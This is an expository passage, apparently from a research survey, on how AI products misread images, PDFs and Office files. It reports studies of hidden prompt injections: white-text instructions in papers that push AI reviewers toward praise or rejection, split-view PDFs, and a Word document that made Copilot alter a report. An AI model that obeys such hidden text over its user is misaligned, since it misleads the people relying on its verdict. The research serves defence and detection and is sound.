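The researchers examined 20 configurations, each consisting of a released model's bicubic resizing step and stated picture sizes before and after resizing. The last column of the table gives the largest change to a pixel value in the smallest pattern they found. Where no pattern fits, it gives the minimum value that this largest change would need to have.

| Shrinks by a factor of | Configurations | Pairs possible | Change needed |
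|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | No | at least 1.6 trillion |
| 2.5 | 1 | No | at least 18,000 |

Of the 20 configurations, 17 allow such pairs, all at whole-number factors. The other three rule out only patterns that cancel exactly and work on any picture, so two particular pictures might still become identical through the final rounding. Four of the 20 configurations, including both at a factor of 1.5, use sizes that differ from the model's default, so their results don't describe those models as people normally run them.

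The researchers then built 45 pairs for three models and computed a digital fingerprint of everything the software passed to each model. The fingerprints matched in all 45 pairs. For two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, they also compared the scores behind the model's decision. The scores were identical in all 18 pairs they compared, but differed in all 18 control pairs, where the changes were of similar size but didn't cancel.

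VisualPRM-8B, the third model, receives a picture as nine tiles and a thumbnail. The tiles shrink by a factor of two and the thumbnail by a factor of six, so the pattern had to cancel at both scales. All 20 pairs for this model passed the fingerprint test. Both views of a picture can lose the same detail, so a second view isn't a safeguard in itself.

### Why looking again does not help

As with the budget spreadsheet, a better model cannot make up for what the software removed. If a model answers "yes" with probability *p* for one picture in a pair, it does the same for the other. "Yes" is right for only one of them, so the model's average accuracy is no better than chance:

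½ × (*p* + (1 − *p*)) = ½

The result holds for any *p*, even if the model reasons for longer, votes over many attempts or is told to look at the picture again. Only new information about the original picture, such as a closer crop, can help.

This matters for products that automatically decide when a model should spend more time on a question. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested two methods for making that decision, one based on the model's own confidence. Both selected further reasoning for all 80 test pairs, although it could not help with any of them.

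A closer crop didn't help much either, because the researchers always used the central half of the picture. Across the 80 pairs, it improved the result for 13, made it worse for seven and changed nothing for 60. They also tried it on 1,280 ordinary test items, where a model judged whether a step of reasoning about a picture was correct. The probability the model gave to the right judgement fell by 2.1 percentage points on average. It rose by 3.5 points when the researchers picked the best of ten crops after seeing the results. A system can recover lost detail only if it crops the right area, which may be hard to identify from a picture that no longer contains the detail.

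Exact pairs are probably very rare in everyday use. None of the 200 pictures taken from standard tests had a size that the software would shrink by a whole-number factor. After resizing the pictures to a suitable size, the researchers could build exact pairs from 48, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Compressing a picture as a JPEG before it reaches the model can also break the match. The pairs are test cases in which the information is certainly missing, and the study doesn't estimate how many ordinary errors have the same cause.

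Different pictures that become identical when shrunk also complicate the choice of a safer resizing method. Quiring and colleagues reported that area resampling, which averages every pixel in a block, resists image-scaling attacks. It prevents an attacker from controlling the result through a few chosen pixels. But at whole-number factors it is a plain average, which turns 10, 90 and 50, 50 into the same pixel, and it allowed identical pairs at every such factor tested. Lanczos resampling prevents these pairs when a picture shrinks by a factor of two or three, but not six or eight. No method in the study prevented them at every scale.

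### Resizing software that disagrees

Resizing also causes problems without an attacker. Developers usually choose a method by name, such as "bilinear", and rely on a software library to implement it. Trail of Bits had to distinguish between libraries because Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow implement methods of the same name differently. The libraries differ in whether they apply antialiasing and in how they align the new pixels with the old ones, and some have had bugs.

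Antialiasing alone can make a large difference. If a resizer shrinks a row that repeats the values 200, 0, 0, 200 to a quarter of its width, each new pixel lies in the middle of a group of four.

| Version of bilinear resampling | Original pixels used for each new pixel in the row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without antialiasing | 2 | 0 |
| With antialiasing | 8 | 100 |

Both versions correctly implement bilinear resampling, but the first averages only the two zeros and returns black, while the second averages the whole pattern and returns medium grey, the true average.

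Cakiroglu and colleagues compared Pillow and torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch, by checking which of their image pairs became identical under each setting. One kind of pair became identical in both libraries under bilinear resampling with antialiasing, while another kind became identical only without antialiasing. In these tests, the exact calculation mattered more than the library, so two libraries can agree if developers match every setting. The researchers did not test OpenCV or TensorFlow.

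A model can lose accuracy when a product resizes pictures differently from the way developers resized them for training. If developers shrink the training pictures with antialiasing and the product shrinks pictures without it, a striped shirt that was grey in training may appear black or show a false pattern. The product reports no error, because both versions are valid pictures. Small print, fabric and fine lines may change a great deal, but photos with smooth surfaces will hardly change, so a test set of ordinary photos could miss the problem. Trail of Bits mentions that library bugs have harmed models' performance in the past but gives no figures.

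The same mismatch can distort quality scores for computer-generated images. Some of these scores use a vision model to compare generated pictures with real ones, and software first shrinks both sets to that model's input size. If the two sets go through different resizers, the score partly measures the difference between the resizers. A team that switches resizing libraries could then appear to have improved or damaged its image generator, even though the generator hasn't changed.

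### Clicks that land in the wrong place

Computer-use agents are models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. Resizing can make them click in the wrong place even if every detail stays legible, because the model measures positions in the resized picture. Anthropic notes that the coordinates Claude returns refer to the resized picture, so developers have to convert them to get positions in the original.

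Suppose an agent uses one of Anthropic's standard-resolution models on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The screenshot exceeds the model's limits, so it is shrunk to 1,456 by 819 under Anthropic's published rules. A button at (1,680, 960) on the screen is at (1,274, 728) in the smaller picture. If the model returns exactly that second position and the agent's software uses it unchanged, the click lands 406 pixels too far left and 232 pixels too high. Multiplying both of the model's coordinates by 1,920/1,456 gives the right position.

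To a user, this looks like a model that can't find buttons. The error grows with distance from the top left corner of the screen, so a quick test on a menu there might not reveal it. The error can also appear or disappear when the model is changed. Anthropic's high-resolution models accept the same screenshot at full size, so the uncorrected software would click accurately with them and miss with a standard model. A 4K screenshot, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, exceeds the size limits of both.

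Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends that developers shrink screenshots themselves before sending them, and calls this the single most effective improvement to clicking accuracy. Developers then know the exact size of the picture the model receives and can convert click positions correctly. Claude Code shrinks every screenshot automatically.

Shrinking the screenshot in advance corrects the coordinates but doesn't restore the lost detail. If a small label or icon becomes illegible at the reduced size, the agent may still choose the wrong button, even if it clicks accurately on the button it chose. Developers can avoid this by sending a crop of the relevant area at full size, but they then have to add the crop's position on the screen to the coordinates the model returns.

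## PDF files and the text a model reads from them

A PDF stores the commands for drawing a page separately from the information about which characters the page contains, and the two can disagree. The text that software extracts from a PDF may therefore not match the visible page, whereas even a badly shrunk screenshot is still computed from the pixels on the user's screen.

### Two readings of one page

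A PDF viewer displays a page by carrying out a list of drawing commands. A command for text typically gives a position, a font and a series of numbers, and the font holds a shape for each number. The viewer draws these shapes without using any information about which letters they represent.

Liu and Ming describe three ways that extraction software can convert the numbers in a PDF's drawing commands into characters. It first looks for a table, stored with the font, that links each number to a character. If there is no table, it can infer the character from the font's name for the shape. If that fails too, it treats the number itself as a character code. A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page, and some extractors return this text instead of the characters in the drawing commands.

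Storing text separately from what the page displays is useful. Many PDFs include only the character shapes they use and number them in their own order, so without a table matching those numbers to characters, a search for "damage" would find nothing and copied text would be gibberish. Replacement text helps a screen reader pronounce a word that the page shows as an ornament. Scanned contracts often have an invisible layer of text behind the picture of each page, which makes them searchable.

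ISO 32000, the standard that defines PDF, doesn't require the text a viewer displays to match the text an extractor returns. Suppose a number in the file selects the shape of an R, but the font's table maps that number to the letter A. The viewer draws an R and the extractor returns an A, and both follow the standard. This mismatch is a nuisance for a person searching or copying text, but in an AI product, the model may receive only the extracted text.

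### Four kinds of mismatch

In their June 2026 study, Liu and Ming call a file with two conflicting readings a "split-view PDF". They found 25 ways to produce one, which they call extraction gaps, and grouped them into four families.

| Family | Gaps | What a person sees | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced meaning | 3 | Ordinary text | Different text, taken from a table or from replacement text |
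| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing, because the text is transparent, covered, tiny or off the page | The hidden text, mixed with the rest |
| Changed reading order | 3 | Text in a sensible order | The same words in another order |
| Faulty font decoding | 8 | Ordinary text | Scrambled, foreign or missing characters |

Font decoding fails when information about a font is missing or incomplete. Viewers usually still draw the right shapes, but extractors have to infer the characters, and their results differ. In one of the test files, the page shows ABC and some extractors return CAB. In another, software reads the stored numbers in pairs and turns Latin text into Chinese characters. Fonts without a character table are common in papers written with LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, so these errors can occur without an attacker.

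Reading order can change because the program that creates a PDF can store the drawing commands in any order. Each command includes its own position, so the page looks the same. Suppose the surveyor's report lists three damaged items on the left and their repair costs on the right, with no cost for the door because it is under warranty.

| Order in the file | Position on the page | Text |
|---|---|---|
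| 1 | Left, first row | Roof |
| 2 | Left, second row | Door |
| 3 | Left, third row | Window |
| 4 | Right, first row | £900 |
| 5 | Right, third row | £150 |

A person reading across the rows sees that the roof costs £900, the window £150 and the door nothing. An extractor that follows the stored order returns "Roof Door Window £900 £150". If the clerk asks what the door will cost, a model may match the second item with the second price and answer £150.

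Sorting the text by its position on the page would fix this example, because it returns "Roof £900 Door Window £150". But on a newspaper page, where people finish the left column before starting the right one, the same rule would join each line in the left column to the line beside it in the right one. An extractor therefore has to guess whether the text is a table or columns of prose. On Liu and Ming's two-column page, which people read row by row, eight of 16 programs returned the wrong order.

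A filter that removes invisible text can't help here, because the page has none. It can't help with replaced meanings or faulty font decoding either, for the same reason.

### Tests on 16 programs and seven services

Liu and Ming began their search for gaps with a machine-readable description of the PDF standard. A language model proposed places where two programs might reasonably interpret a file differently, which the researchers turned into 532 groups of test files. Open-source PDF programs interpreted 154 of these groups differently, and in 72 of them the extracted text differed. The researchers then merged groups with the same cause and checked that the visible page stayed stable, which left the 25 gaps. They found no direct counterpart for 14 of them in earlier work on attacks through PDFs.

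They then tested 16 programs or chains of programs that process PDFs. Ten of these can both display a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared the text each one extracted with its own picture of the page. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with nine. Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, had 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because it returned no usable text for several of the files with faulty fonts, and the researchers didn't count these failures as mismatches.

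The other six programs, which only supply text for further processing, returned misleading text for between 10 and 20 gaps each. Docling, the converter that lost the red and highlighted text in the study of policy documents, returned misleading text for 18.

To test whether faulty extraction changes a model's answer, Liu and Ming put the gaps into realistic one-page documents and sent them to seven commercial services through the companies' own APIs. The model had to summarise a short news article in some tests and answer a question about the page in others. The false content was a harmless claim or a wrong answer, not an instruction. The researchers made ten separate calls for each document and counted a gap as working if the model gave the false content at least once.

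By this measure, between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps worked on each service. None of the 1,260 control tests, which used the same visible pages and questions but without the gaps, produced the false content, so the models weren't making these errors by chance.

Counting a single success in ten calls is a lenient standard, but it hardly inflated the totals. The false content appeared at least once in 169 combinations of gap, service and type of task, and in 161 of those it appeared in at least eight of the ten calls, so a service's software seems either to let a particular gap through or to block it.

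The totals are a poor measure of everyday risk, though, because a rare defect in a font counts as much as white text on a white page, which anyone can produce in a word processor. Hidden text accounts for 11 of the 25 gaps, so a service that lets most of it through gets a high total even if it handles the other families well. Gemini 3 had the lowest total, 12, and 10 of those were hidden text.

Each test document in this comparison was one page long and written for the study. In a long document, the false content might be in a passage that the product never retrieves. The tests also date from March 2026, and companies have since released newer models. Liu and Ming reported the gaps to all seven companies before submitting their paper.

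### One model, several results

The table shows how many of the 25 gaps worked on five models through different routes.

| Model | Company's own programming interface | Another company's cloud | Company's web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | – | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | – | 14 |

Four gaps that worked on GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's interface failed on Microsoft's Azure. Three of them hide text by making it extremely small or moving it off the page. Those three also stopped working on OpenAI's interface with GPT-5.5, which brought its total down to 18. Because they had failed on Azure even with the older model, a change in how the software handles files is a likelier explanation for both results than better judgement in the newer model.

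The results for Anthropic's models support the same conclusion. The same 15 gaps worked on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which range from small and cheap to large and capable. If noticing the false content were a matter of skill, the more capable models should have noticed more of it. If the tests used the path that adds page images to the text, the models received an image of the correct page and still repeated the false text.

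Gemini's web chat is the clearest case. No gap worked there on one-page files, which suggests that the product gave the model only pictures of the pages. Liu and Ming then put harmless filler pages before the test page. No gap worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, more than through Google's programming interface. Users see no sign of a switch, but the researchers suspect that the product changes to extracted text because processing many pictures is expensive.

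Turning every page into a picture is the strongest defence Liu and Ming tested, provided the product does this for documents of any length. Filters for hidden text are less effective. Kimi K2.6's software removed most hidden paragraphs but let through short hidden additions within a visible line.

Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing so, passed misleading text to the model for 16 and 17 of the gaps, respectively. They were unaffected by two of the others only because their extractors ignore replacement text, an accessibility feature.

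The researchers can't inspect the companies' software, so they infer how it works from the answers. The inference is strongest where the model stayed the same and only the route changed, as with GPT-5.4. The web chats are harder to interpret because a chat product may also give the model different standing instructions.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

The best-documented use of hidden text in real documents is in academic publishing. Journals and conferences send each manuscript to other researchers for peer review, and some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and ask it to assess the paper. An author who expects this can hide an instruction for the chatbot in the PDF, telling it to praise the paper.

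In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported such instructions in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries (Price, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*). Ten days later, the journal Nature reported that it had found 18 papers, all related to computer science, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers* describes two examples in white text, one at the end of the abstract and one among the results.

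Some researchers suggested that hidden instructions could expose reviewers who use AI without permission. Zhicheng Lin, who wrote a commentary on the affair, replied that consistently asking for praise looks more like an attempt to influence the verdict. Lin also cautioned that finding an instruction doesn't show how often it changed a review, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

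The trick has spread to other fields. In August 2026, Techdirt's *prompt injection* page covered a person without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught.

### How much the instructions change a review

The first experiments suggested that the real hidden instructions had little effect. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of them to two papers that a leading conference had rejected, then had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of ten for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. When asked, it confirmed that the hidden text was present, so the text had reached it.

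The researchers' own instructions worked much better. They tested each one on 26 papers that human reviewers had rejected, using four different requests for a review, which produced 1,040 reviews per instruction. The most effective instruction raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. Because GPT-4o already rated these rejected papers almost eight on average, the first instruction had little room to make a difference.

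In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) had three small models, already old at the time, review versions of one urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. Adding invisible white text to the paper raised the average scores, on a scale of one to five, from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. The share of reviews that recommended acceptance rose from zero to nearly 100%, and the share that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%.

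A larger study, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts. The researchers first asked each model whether to accept a paper, then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). Warning the models about hidden recommendations lowered the rate only to 76.8%, and the researchers concluded that a warning does not meaningfully help. After the warning, DeepSeek's model pointed out the hidden text in 61.1% of the papers but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%.

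Those totals come mostly from an unusual kind of attack. The models had initially accepted about nine papers in ten, so most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which no author would want. The results differ between instructions to reject and instructions to accept.

| Hidden instruction | Cases | Recommendation changed | Changed despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the paper | 643 | 86% | 81% |
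| Accept the paper | 77 | 75% | 40% |

The warning cut the success rate by almost half for instructions that a dishonest author might use. Even the 75% may be too high, because the researchers didn't repeat the reviews without hidden text. A model that accepts nine papers in ten could easily accept a rejected one at the second attempt, even without hidden text. They also used Word files, so white text is a problem outside PDFs too.

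Newer models still have this weakness. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on 898 conference papers. The PDF displayed a harmless notice where the extracted text contained an instruction, so selecting the page to look for white text would reveal nothing unusual. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to ratings high enough for acceptance, but its effect varied sharply between model families.

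All these experiments measure a model's verdict, which may differ from a journal's decision because a reviewer may ignore the chatbot and an editor usually has several reviews. The machine learning conference ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned AI or to one that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This suggests that permitting AI use didn't let the models determine the decisions, though the experiment didn't involve hidden instructions from authors. However, in a survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway.

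### Conferences and publishers respond

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets organisers reject a paper without review if its authors break the rules, and give those authors' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

ICML's organisers also used hidden text, to catch reviewers who broke the ban on AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each paper, software picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of picking any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contains both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had received the PDF. The organisers estimated the probability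 of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001, and a person checked every match.

The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Many of them had to review because they had submitted their own papers, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

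The 1% can't be compared directly with the 22.5% in Dudík's survey, because the 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed some help from AI, and the 22.5% is a share of the survey respondents who were banned from using it. The hidden phrases also detect only people who upload the PDF and paste the model's text into their review, so they would miss someone who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the method became public early in the review period, so careful reviewers could avoid it.

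NeurIPS, the third of these conferences, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, criticised "treating your reviewers as suspects". Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made some of the instructions visible. Auer at first recommended rejecting one paper because its authors seemed to have planted them, but realised the mistake after seeing similar text in a second paper. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), when reviewers asked about the instructions, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI.

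This way of catching reviewers works only as long as products pass hidden text to the model. A chatbot that processed only images of the pages would not read text hidden by dishonest authors, but it would also miss the hidden text that organisers use to catch reviewers.

Journals were slower to act. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained hidden instructions to praise it. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher found that the article had breached its editorial policies. The authors confirmed that they had added the text, in tiny white type, to a revised manuscript. Neither the journal's reviewers nor its production staff removed it before publication.

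Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an instruction hidden in a figure of an online manuscript, in tiny letters that exactly matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found it by searching the PDF for a likely word. The version later published in a journal did not contain the text.

### Detecting planted text

A publisher could scan every submission for hidden text, but much of what it found would be harmless, such as the searchable text layer behind a scanned page. A useful detector has to distinguish harmful hidden text from harmless hidden text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, July 2026) provides a collection of test files for this purpose.

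The researchers generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, notices and worksheets, and made variants of them. Of the 29,322 files in the full collection, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The rest are clean documents and harmless look-alikes, which the researchers matched to the files with instructions so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that a PDF had been modified. They trained detectors on most of the collection and tested them on 2,919 files made from base documents not used in training: 973 with instructions, 973 look-alikes and 973 clean ones.

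| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's filter for malicious prompts, on extracted text | 0.390 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Best trained model using only the file's structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and extracted text | 0.960 |
| Word statistics from extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-statistics model's perfect score is misleading because the software that created the test files wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker, and the model learned to recognise the marker and other artificial phrases. The researchers removed these clues before training the hybrid detector, so they treat its 0.960 as the main result. PromptGuard missed three quarters of the instructions even though it received the extracted text.

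The hybrid detector missed only two of the 973 planted instructions, but it raised 78 false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that all 78 were on look-alikes, the harmless files that most resembled an attack, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of them. In a collection of 10,000 such files with ten real attacks among them, it would raise about 800 false alarms to catch the ten. A person would have to check every flagged file, or the product would block many legitimate documents.

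The detector also gave the file with an instruction a higher score than its look-alike in all 973 pairs. This result is of limited use to a publisher, who receives one file and has no look-alike to compare it with.

The 8% could be higher or lower for real documents. The paper gives few details of what the look-alikes contain, so they may differ from common kinds of hidden text, such as the layer behind a scan. The detector also had trouble with hiding methods missing from its training files. When the first letters of successive words or lines spelled out the instruction, it ranked the planted file above the harmless one in only 42.4% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

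CrackedPDFs covers only hidden instructions, so it doesn't train a detector to flag the surveyor's table, where the order of visible words causes the harm, or a false claim that contains no command. Even when a file does contain hidden instructions, it may not show whether the author was dishonest. ICML's organisers planted hidden instructions for a model, just as a dishonest author would. A detector would be right to flag both, but they differ in who added the text and why, which Auer got wrong at first.

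## Office files and the values a model reads from them

A PDF fixes the position of every character on the page, but Word, Excel and PowerPoint files leave more of the rendering to the application that opens them. Excel, for example, calculates formulas and applies number formats before it displays a sheet. An extractor that skips these steps can return figures that do not appear on the displayed sheet.

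### An archive of linked parts

Since 2007, Office has saved files by default in Office Open XML, a family of formats with the extensions .docx, .xlsx and .pptx. Each file is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts, most of them in XML, a text format that labels data with tags. According to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, a user can usually look inside a spreadsheet by changing its extension to .zip. The archive has one part for each worksheet and separate parts for other data, such as cell styles.

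A Word file stores its main text in one part and its headers, footers, footnotes and comments in others. A PowerPoint slide is a list of shapes, each with its own coordinates, and many of them contain text. Office follows the links between the parts and assembles the page, sheet or slide that a person sees.

Ecma International's *OfficeXML White Paper* (2008) introduces the standard and says its goal is to ensure that the programs that write and read a document interpret it the same way. But the specification has more than 5,000 pages, and few extractors attempt all of it. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes extractors as partial parsers, built for speed, portability or broad coverage of text. Their programmers must therefore make the choices about content, display rules and order that Li identified.

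### One cell, several values

In Li's budget spreadsheet, the worksheet part contains the number 1,000,000 and a reference to a style. The style is in another part and refers to a number format that makes Excel divide the number by 1,000 before displaying it. To get the $1,000 that a person sees, an extractor has to follow both references and do the division. If it reads only the worksheet part, it returns 1,000,000.

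Microsoft documents this kind of scaling as a normal feature and gives an example in which 12000 appears as 12. It lets accountants present large figures in thousands or millions without changing the stored values.

Li tested seven spreadsheet extractors on a cell with such a format. Six returned the stored 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika, a general-purpose converter, returned $1,000. But Liu and colleagues tested eight extractors, including Tika, on a number format that displays fixed characters whatever the cell contains, and all eight returned the stored number.

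Returning the stored number isn't a bug in itself. Microsoft's *Stop showing rounded numbers* explains that Excel uses the full number in calculations and shows it in the formula bar, so a reviewer who clicked on the budget total could see the difference. Excel's own exports also differ in which value they write. If someone has changed a cell's display format, the XML export writes the underlying value, according to Microsoft, whereas saving a sheet as CSV usually writes the displayed value.

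Some libraries let the programmer choose how to read a cell. PhpSpreadsheet's *Behind the Mask* describes three options: the underlying value or formula, the result of the formula, or the text that Excel displays. The displayed text may have lost decimal places or may not contain a number at all. In a forum thread titled *EXCEL cell value is different from displayed value*, a user of the automation program UiPath warns that with display formats switched on, the program reads a row of # signs if the column is too narrow for the number.

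Formulas add another possible value, because a spreadsheet stores each formula together with the last result that a program calculated for it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the stored result is 92,874, but Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and displays 57,299. All eight extractors returned the stored result. Even two extractors from the same library can differ. *XSSFExcelExtractor does not format formula results like the streaming based extractor* (Fanning, 2023) reported such a difference in Apache POI, which Tika uses to handle Office files, and POI's developers fixed it.

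### What ten extractors include and leave out

In November 2026, Li published measurements of ten widely used open-source extractors. Li first analysed the code of the underlying libraries to list where in an Office file they could read text. An ordinary search would have missed most of these places. For one PowerPoint library, such a search found two types of XML element, while Li's method found 179.

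An extractor may not output all the text its underlying library reads, so Li also ran all ten extractors on test files. Each location in these files held a different *canary*, a harmless marker string that shows whether the text there gets through. Li noted whether a person would see each canary in Office's default view. For 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor returned text hidden in that view or dropped text visible in it.

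| Format | Unseen text returned | Visible text dropped | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Returned speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the slide's edge |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes |
| Excel | 5 | 3 | Returned hidden sheets and rows, dropped sheet names and chart text |
| Total | 19 | 12 | |

By default, python-docx, a common library for Word files, left out six kinds of visible text, including headers. An assistant that relied on it could treat the surveyor's report as final even if the report had the word "Draft" in its header.

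Some of the 19 kinds of unseen text have ordinary uses. Speaker notes count as unseen because the slide show omits them, but the presenter wrote them and may want them in a summary. An extractor could return them to the model labeled as text the audience never saw.

An extractor that reads more of a file can miss less visible text but return more text that readers never see. Across the three formats, Tika dropped only one kind of visible text, the fewest of the extractors that handle all three, but it returned 15 of the 19 kinds of unseen text, the most of any extractor. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in August 2026, in a separate study of 13 extraction tools and 21 kinds of divergence. The two broadest tools, markitdown and Tika, returned misleading content for 17 and 16 of these kinds. The much narrower python-docx did so for only one of the eight that concern Word, mostly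 because it ignores so much of the file. A developer who switches to a broader tool to recover missing footers may therefore also extract unseen text.

Changing the extractor matters more for Word files than for Excel files. The Word tools that Liu and colleagues tested differed considerably in which parts of a file they read, but most spreadsheet tools read the same grid of cells and return much the same stored values. Liu and colleagues also traced the default handling of Office files in 16 popular open-source AI projects to a small group of extractors, and four of the projects used markitdown.

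### Order and word boundaries

An extractor may return exactly the visible words but in the wrong order. The Office standard defines no reading order for the shapes on a slide. Li made a slide with four text boxes in two rows, A and B above C and D, and raised the right-hand box in each row slightly. A person would still read A, B, C, D.

| Extractor | Order returned | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|
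| Docling | A B C D | Row by row, as a person reads |
| markitdown, unstructured | B A D C | Exact height first, then left to right |
| python-pptx, Tika | C A D B | Order in which the file lists the boxes |

Sorting boxes by exact vertical position is reasonable when each row lines up, but if B sits slightly higher than A in the same row, B comes first. Such misalignments can easily arise when someone drags boxes by hand.

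Extracting text in the wrong order can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li spread the clause "Contractor indemnifies Client", which requires the contractor to cover the client's losses, over three text boxes. Four of the five extractors would return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which puts the obligation on the client. A filter that compared the words on the slide with the extracted words would find no difference.

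Word files raise a similar problem within a single word. Word stores text in fragments called runs, and editing often splits a word across several runs. All six Word extractors that Li tested join neighbouring runs, which is usually correct. But in one of Li's files, a hidden run containing "un" came just before the visible word "authorized", so an extractor that also reads hidden text returns "unauthorized".

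### How common these features are

Li searched 2,229 real files from a public research collection and national open-data portals for the features behind these differences.

| File type | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel (917 files) | Number format that materially changes the displayed value | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |
| Word (1,000 files) | Footer | 56% |
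| Word | Header | 24% |
| Word | Footnote | 13% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text beyond the slide's edge | 5% |

These percentages don't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer. Many footers contain only a page number, which a summary doesn't need. The rates also depend on the collection. In another set of 2,000 spreadsheets, Liu and colleagues found each of two kinds of hidden sheet in fewer than 2% of files. Their study covers different number formats from Li's, so it doesn't test the 7% figure.

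Still, these features are common enough that models will misread some files even without an attacker. A finance department that displays its budget in thousands creates the same mismatch as Li's test file, in which a cell displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000. A security filter that flagged every footer or set of speaker notes would flag most Word documents and presentations.

Scale errors matter especially in finance, because other calculations depend on the first figure. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, accepts answers with a missing currency symbol or thousands separator, but never an amount in the wrong unit. A model working from the extracted budget could fail such a test even if its arithmetic was all correct.

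Layout can also cause a wrong answer. *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, describes a spreadsheet whose column headings took up several rows. The model's code looked for headings in the wrong row and failed to find the requested cell. After several more attempts, the model took a number from an unrelated summary and answered 4000 instead of 800. The model was partly at fault, since it wrote the code and then gave a figure it had no good reason to trust.

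None of these misreadings is a prompt injection. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a prompt injection in which hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report and copy the instructions into it.

### Results for eight products

In October 2026, Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five kinds of file: a compliance report with a false claim of certification in hidden text, a pump manual with the maximum pressure in its footer, a spreadsheet with a scaled total, the slide with the indemnity clause, and an audit report with the hidden prefix. Each product processed each kind of file ten times, for a total of 400 trials. A trial counted as misled if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

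| Product | Misled overall | Hidden claim | Missing footer | Scaled total | Reversed clause | Hidden prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude | 80% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 82% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
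| Claude Code | 24% | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
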